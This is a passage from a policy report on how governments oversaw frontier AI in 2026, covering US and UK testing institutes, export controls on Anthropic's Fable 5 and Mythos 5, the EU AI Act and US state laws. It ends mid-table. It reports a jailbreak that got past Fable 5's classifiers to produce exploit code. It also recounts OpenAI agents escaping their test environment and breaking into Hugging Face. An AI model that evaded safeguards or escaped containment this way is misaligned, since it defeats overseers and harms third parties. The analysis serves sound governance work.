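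CAISI then lost two directors in three months. In April 2026, the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and dismissed him within days. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* attributes the dismissal to his ties to Anthropic. But in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction.

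Burns may have lost the job because the administration was already in a public dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Keeping a developer's former employees out of such a post could also be a reasonable precaution against regulatory capture. The British institute handled a similar conflict of interest differently. Its co-founder and chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, which removed the financial conflict and let the institute keep his expertise.

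Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, replaced Burns. He resigned in July, after about three months. An official said his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI, although he had led NIST for only a few weeks. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) carried the department's announcement. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none in November.

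CAISI also largely stopped publishing reports. In June, The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of the order and put the centre's total at more than forty evaluations. The British institute still published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

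A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers, which is a reasonable argument for secrecy. But the British institute also handles secret material and still publishes its main findings. Publication also has commercial uses. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that more research by the centre's experts would help American companies that build models and the tests for them.

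### Two readings of the move towards the White House

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump ordered the government at the end of September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. A more important change followed in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to two men at the White House, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

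The Associated Press confirmed the outline on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Two former officials said the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

Critics think the centre is losing its independence. They worry that political staff could alter or mute its findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. The informality also makes it hard for outsiders to find out who gives the instructions or to hold that person responsible.

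Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leadership closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. This argument has some force, because the centre's findings matter only if they reach someone who can act on them. The administration had used export controls in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, so the people near the president clearly had some power to act.

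Both readings could be correct. Staff who report to the White House may have more influence over decisions and less freedom to disagree with them. The critics raised a fear but gave no example of an altered finding. However, if the technical staff's conclusions stay secret, nobody outside government can tell whether leaders have overruled them. Ending publication therefore seems to damage independence more than the new reporting line does, and it makes the effect of that change harder to judge.

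The administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and organisations on the left and right wrote to ask for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### What Britain has built

The British institute opened in November 2023 and soon had £100 million of government money. By May 2026, the government had committed £360 million, and the institute had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October, without saying how many years it would cover.

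These are totals, so they aren't directly comparable with CAISSI's yearly allocation of $10 million. The AP put that allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which implies that the institute gets about $80 million (£60 million) a year.

A minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025). The institute says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes performance in some areas as doubling every eight months.

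In July 2026, the institute also found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A test of a closed model can therefore give even governments that cannot run such tests themselves a few months' warning of what anyone will be able to download.

The institute can also deliver unwelcome conclusions. It wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, and that it was "highly uncertain" about whether capabilities would outrun control, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter is weak evidence of the institute's independence, though, because it supported Burnham's own case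 for international rules and he asked the institute to publish it.

### How Britain lost access to new models

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September 2026 without giving it to the British institute first. It did give comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Next Web. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, describes the institute's earlier access as patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, the US government.

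The suspicion looked justified later that month, when the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had now declined twice within a month to submit a model.

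The administration dropped its request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Britain's AI minister said the institute had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, 2026). The institute's staff and budget had not changed during the dispute. It regained access through negotiations with developers and the US government, and it could lose it again in the same way.

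### Can the British government act on the findings?

No British law lets the government block a model's release on the grounds that the institute has found it dangerous. In 2024, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised a bill that would make the voluntary testing agreements binding on leading developers and turn the institute into a public body at arm's length from his department. But the government's programme for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026 included no such bill, as Jones (2026) pointed out in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*.

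A week later, an MP asked a minister whether voluntary commitments were enough. The minister answered that existing rules already cover AI systems at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. New powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 also let the government apply requirements on illegal content to previously unregulated chatbots. These powers could help with a chatbot that produces illegal material for the public, but they are poorly suited to a model that a developer uses only internally, or one that is dangerous because it might escape human control.

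Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* quotes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, as saying that the government lacks "the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that voluntary safeguards are "imperfect and fragile".

The government has since moved somewhat closer to legislating. In September 2026, it refused to support a ban on developing superintelligent AI but left open narrower measures on national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. In October, it began to consider changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) mentions better protection for essential services against AI that evades human oversight, and ways to report serious incidents and near misses.

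Parliament had not passed the bill by the end of November. The bill's main duties concern the security of services such as hospitals, energy and water, and it would not require developers to submit models for testing. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they may still decline.

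### What money and staff do and do not measure

The difference between either centre and a leading developer is enormous:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| CAISSI's yearly allocation | $10 million |
| The British institute's yearly budget, implied by the AP's comparison | About $80 million |
| Training one leading model | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Possible value of Anthropic, as of May 2026 | $900 billion |

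A company's value indicates how much money it could raise, though it is not the same as its budget. Selling 1% of Anthropic at that price would bring in $9 billion, enough to fund CAISI for 900 years. Anthropic also employs thousands of people, compared with about 100 at the British institute, though most of Anthropic's staff do not test models for dangerous abilities.

The gap matters most for recruitment. The British institute can pay staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. If all 100 employees earned the maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, about a quarter of the implied annual budget, so the pay limit is probably a bigger obstacle than the total budget. At the same maximum salary, CAISI's whole allocation would pay for only about 50 people and leave nothing for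 computing.

A testing centre doesn't need to match a developer's spending, however, because finding a flaw is much cheaper than building a model. A small British team got past OpenAI's safeguards with an afternoon's work. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support. Its staff may find the tests useful, but a developer also has reason to prefer a tester that can't block its models to a regulator that can.

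Budgets are also a bad measure of access to models. In September 2026, the British institute had about eight times CAISSI's budget but could not test Mythos 5.1, while American testers could. CAISSI's allocation may understate what the United States spends on testing, because an intelligence agency's classified tests would appear in a different budget. Congress could enlarge the centre, as several bills propose, but more money would not by itself restore its public reports or give it a permanent director.

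A testing centre's budget will probably matter more as models improve. An agent that can work for days takes longer to test than a chatbot that answers in seconds, and the British results show that testers who stop early can underestimate what an agent can do. A centre whose budget stays at $10 million would have to test fewer models or test each one less thoroughly.

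## How the US government controlled model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

The testing centre in the US Commerce Department cannot block a model, but in June 2026 another part of the department used export controls to much the same effect. Its order led Anthropic to withdraw two new models from customers worldwide. Two weeks later, OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. Congress had passed no law requiring approval for a release. The episode therefore tests the claim that a country without an AI regulator cannot stop a dangerous model.

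### A voluntary review for models that can hack

The policy grew out of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, when the company withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. Anthropic worked with officials from about that time on what became Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying and code-breaking, and several other agencies 60 days to set up a review:

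1. The agencies develop a classified test of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

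Developers could decline to take part, and the order ruled out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence. Like most executive orders, it also gave them no rights they could enforce in court, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge the NSA's decision about its model.

The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological virus, or that might escape its developer's control, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyberattacks. OpenAI said within days that it would take part, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

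### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that seemed to be for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, in or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

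The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. The concern came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, with this method, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The risk-analysis company RANE (2026) reported that the White House was also worried about China's access to Mythos 5.

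The department lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. Tech Policy Press noted that the permission included foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

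By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", words that the head of a licensing agency might have used.

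### A request to OpenAI and an unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Although no legal order required it to, OpenAI instead offered a preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July, 12 days after the planned release, the news site Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

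By early July, officials were also negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for future releases (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the framework the executive order called for. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The large developers had read it by then, but officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

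Developers have several reasons to follow the framework even if they would rather ignore it. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy notes that the test is secret, so a company has to talk to the government to find out whether its model is covered. The government also helps to choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially valuable. Reddy also considers that a developer might decline and bet that nothing would happen, though this would have been risky after June.

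American testers have continued to get early access to models since the framework was finished, including Mythos 5.1 in September. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* reports that Anthropic added the model to its platform for government customers while its legal dispute with the Pentagon continued. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell which of these models went through it or whether officials asked for changes.

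### What existing law allowed

*Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a survey from the Institute for Law & AI, found that the US government could not track and license AI hardware, or the training and release of frontier models, without a new law. But it identified many existing powers that could do part of the job. The table compares four of them with what the government did in 2026.

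| Existing power | What it might allow, according to the survey | What the government did in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Requiring a licence to send software or data abroad or to share it with foreigners | Barred all foreign nationals from two models |
| Information powers in the Defense Production Act | Making developers report on training and safety tests, as the Biden administration did | Invited developers to offer access |
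| Voluntary agreements under the same act | Letting developers agree on safety standards without breaking antitrust law | Asked one developer to limit one release |
| Emergency economic powers | Requiring safety tests before a developer sells its service abroad | Did not rely on them in the letter to Anthropic |

The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. In their survey, Bullock and colleagues correctly thought the government was likely to make further use of export controls for AI, and they described the instrument that Commerce later chose, the "is informed" letter. The department normally puts an item on a public list, which can take months of consultation. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement at once on the company that receives it. Nvidia received one in August 2022 about sales of AI chips to China and Russia.

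Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of Commerce's letter to Anthropic unprecedented. Earlier letters about chips had covered sales to particular countries or buyers, but this one applied to every foreign national in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the rules the letter cited deals with military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia. The letter didn't explain how the models served military intelligence.

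It is also unclear whether using Fable 5 counts as an export. The trained parameters stayed on servers, and users only sent questions and received answers. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States controlled technology or source code counts as exporting it. But the department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as an export, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

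The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice Anthropic has complained about. The essay in the Harvard Law Review casts doubt on this reply because the rules also exempt the machine-readable form of ordinary software, which skilled people can partly convert back into source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped somebody build a cyberweapon. He thinks the government's authority was plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill's supporters evidently thought that existing law did not clearly cover remote access.

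A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. Courts rarely settle a new legal question within a week, so an administration can use a power it may not have, get what it wants and withdraw the order before a judge rules on whether it was lawful.

### Who the order could not reach

Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic could not separate Americans from foreigners. An export control doesn't forbid a release, so a developer that checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans under the same letter.

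The order also didn't stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models inside the company. Although this matters little if the worry is Chinese hackers, it is a serious gap if the worry is that a model might sabotage its developer's work or escape control. The order could even make that second danger worse because, as Rozenshtein notes, it might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

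Published software is mostly exempt from export controls, partly to protect free speech. Courts struck down rules against publishing encryption software in the 1990s, and Bullock and colleagues expected rules against publishing AI models to face similar legal trouble. Export controls are therefore strongest against a model on a company's servers, which the company can switch off anyway, and weakest against an open-weight model, which nobody can recall. The R Street Institute argues more generally that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is good for downloaded models but fails for Fable 5, because Anthropic's control of access was a chokepoint and the order took effect within hours.

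### Was the intervention right?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the administration's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government used export controls reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused. He also said the jailbreak gave users something that worked like a cyberweapon.

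There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on such a report, even one that might be wrong. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 was the same model behind stronger safeguards, so a general method of bypassing them would have given anyone its abilities. Suppose a real breach would have done fifty times as much harm as a needless suspension, and the suspension would have prevented that harm. Ordering it was then worthwhile if the chance of a real breach was above one in fifty.

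Anthropic replied that the danger was not real and that the demonstration had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws. When Anthropic repeated the tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. It argued that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases, because no developer can prevent them all. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

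Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claims are specific enough for others to check, and the government published no technical evidence against them. On the public evidence, the reported jailbreak looks minor. The same trick might have produced something worse on other software, and officials may have known things they could not publish. The Center for American Progress, although very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

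According to Anthropic, the government's own testers had also helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Three days after the launch, the government withdrew the model because of a report from Amazon. That would be reasonable if Amazon had found something new and serious. Otherwise, the people who made the decision either did not consult the testers or did not accept their judgement. The letter gave no technical reasons, so there is no way to tell which of these happened.

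### Power and speed without the rest

One premise of the argument in the first section was that no public body has the means to find out about dangerous work and stop it. The June order shows that this was partly wrong. The government had enough legal power to take a leading model off the market, and it acted three days after the release. A licensing agency on the FDA's timetable would have needed months to reach a decision.

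The government did much worse on the other questions about oversight capacity. It learned about the jailbreak from Amazon, which happened to look for one. The administration had technical staff at CAISI and the NSA, but Londoño (2026) notes in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* that it justified the order with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. CAISI, with a budget of $10 million a year, was a small source of expertise for a decision that affected hundreds of millions of users. The decision was not independent of politics either, because the order came from a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss at any time.

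Developers also had no public standard to meet. Nobody outside the government knew which jailbreaks were serious enough to justify an order, what Anthropic had to do to end it, or how to appeal. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. If Anthropic's tests are right, the method in Amazon's report would probably score low on added ability. A government could use a similar scale to decide when to act, but it would need its own staff to do the scoring.

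### When the regulator becomes the danger

The harsher criticism is that a government with this power may be more dangerous than the models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without authority from Congress. It imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. A president could also delay one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family had invested, or demand changes to a model's output as a condition of release.

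Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, dislikes drug-style approval for AI but thinks the present arrangement may be worse. An agency like the FDA must decide on technical grounds, within limits set by Congress, and companies can dispute its reasons. The White House has none of these constraints. It can use any available legal tool, and a company that declines a "voluntary" test doesn't know how the government will respond.

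Both critics cite Anthropic's treatment as a warning. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February, after the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated, writing that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The government reportedly did not plan to impose such controls on other models with similar abilities.

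This is good evidence of hostility, but weaker evidence that hostility caused the order. Anthropic got its models back after 18 days. Two weeks after the order, the administration also delayed OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with it, for 12 days. If Sacks's account is accurate, the administration first made a request to Anthropic, as it did to OpenAI, and issued the order only after Anthropic refused. Without published reasons, retaliation is hard to rule out, and even an honest administration would have trouble proving that it had treated the two companies alike.

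In the first section's invented figures, an oversight body lowered the ten-year risk of catastrophe from 4.5% to 3.0%. If control over releases also gave a government a 2% chance of using powerful AI to make itself impossible to remove, and this were equally bad, the total risk would be about 5%. That is higher than the 4.5% risk with no oversight body.

But that comparison assumes that the government would have no such control without an oversight body. In June 2026 it had no AI regulator and exercised that control anyway. If the 2% applies with or without a regulator, it is not a reason to leave the law as it is, and a regulator bound by published rules might even reduce it. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against secret, unlimited discretion than against regulation as such. Both the Center for American Progress and Londoño draw that conclusion and want Congress to write the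 rules.

Anthropic said on the day of the order that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power in an essay earlier that month, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism.

The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. This would keep most of the speed that made the June order effective. A time limit would be especially useful, because officials would have an incentive to publish their reasons if the restriction would otherwise lapse. Disclosure could still be difficult when the reason is a working method of attack. Officials might have to show the details to a judge in private and give the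 public only a summary.

Under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing up the NSA's role. It recommends that research centres that already do secret government work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The standards agency NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners. That would make it harder to favour one political party or company unnoticed, but federal agencies would still make the final decision, and a president could still pressure them.

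## AI laws already enacted in the European Union and US states

The US government had no published standard to apply when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that impose duties on frontier developers. These laws are an early test of whether giving a public body legal authority over these companies changes what the companies do.

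### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. National authorities enforce much of it, including most rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

A developer that offers such a model in the EU must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to a model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it considers the risk high enough.

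The Act gives the Commission four main powers over these developers:

- It can demand documents and other information.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk.
- It can require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

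A developer that refuses the European Commission access to a model for an evaluation risks a fine, which could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power to require access, so developers can refuse it. A recall by the Commission would take a model off the European market but would not stop the developer from using it in California. A developer that dislikes the rules can also withhold a model from Europe altogether.

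The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In April 2026, the British institute had access to Mythos but the AI Office did not, although only the AI Office was backed by a law.

By early December 2026, the Commission had held its powers for four months. That is too short a time to judge them by the number of fines, since a contested case against a large company can take years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law, but the comparison runs only to June 2026, so it covers the text of the rules and not their enforcement.

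The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, though many of them worked on things other than regulation, including promoting European AI. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise both regulated and promoted nuclear power. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, which could help catch risks the office misses.

Even in Europe, developers make many of the important judgements. In 2025 the Commission approved a code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that signatories define their own risk levels and decide which risks are acceptable. The AI Office can dispute these decisions, but it needs enough expertise to do so.

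The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would postpone the rules on high-risk uses, in some cases until August 2028, but keep the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It would also put the AI Office in charge of supervising applications that a developer builds on its own model, which would give the office more work.

### How California gave up a new agency

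California came close to creating a specialised regulator. In 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, whose first version would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent the division safety certifications and paid fees towards its costs. Legislators removed the division before the final vote and left a smaller board that would have helped update the rules.

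The final bill was still much stricter than anything a US state has enacted since. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. California's attorney general could have sued developers whose failure to do so caused harm. CSIS adds that developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, which was one of the bill's most controversial requirements.

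Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then commissioned an expert report, which stressed transparency. A year after the veto, he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection to SB 1047 could also be made to SB 53.

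Lobbying by technology companies also weakened SB 53, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In one such change, according to CSIS, legislators added a requirement in July 2025 that developers hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the bill was final. Developers now only have to disclose the extent to which they used such evaluators.

### What SB 53 requires

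SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model above the threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
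- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of its risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and not retaliate against them.

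GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the reasoning behind this design. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their own safety practices and asks for evidence that officials can check. The state aims to learn enough about the risks to write better rules later.

The most useful change makes a developer's safety framework binding. A company that broke its own promises used to risk little more than embarrassment, but the attorney general can now seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the company writes the framework itself and can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty per violation is also small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue test and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion.

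The Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares the state for disasters such as earthquakes, receives the reports. SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or stop a release.

### The hack that nobody had to report

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

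The wording of the law helps to explain this. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and the result is death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
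3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and the result is death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody and does limited damage could normally qualify only under the fourth description, and a developer can argue that it does not qualify, because its agents deceived no one. This is a serious flaw in a law meant to provide early warning. The Davis-Besse incident, which foreshadowed Three Mile Island, injured nobody, and a nuclear regulator that collected reports only of injuries would have missed it.

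Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047, which defined a reportable incident more broadly. Its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the action still had to increase the risk of mass casualties or very large damage, so OpenAI might also have disputed that the incident was reportable under SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is now close to SB 53 in most respects, but it creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Kwon and Casper explain that large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with this office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. California has no such register, so its officials must work out for themselves which companies SB 53 covers.

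| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible body | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
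| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can order a model's withdrawal | Yes | No | No |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

RAISE has the faster reporting deadline and the register, but Kwon and Casper point out that it lacks SB 53's whistleblower protection. The omission is significant because an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report is false.

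Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside evaluation, according to CSIS. The first version of New York's RAISE included a similar requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's proposed requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

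### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

When legislators chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold, no research had shown that models became dangerous at that level. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics of SB 1047 mostly feared that it would soon cover too many models, because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

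Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which let a developer get more capability from the same amount of computation.

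Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, then after t years it needs

10²⁶ / 6ᵗ operations.

| Time | Operations needed for the same capability | Above California's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
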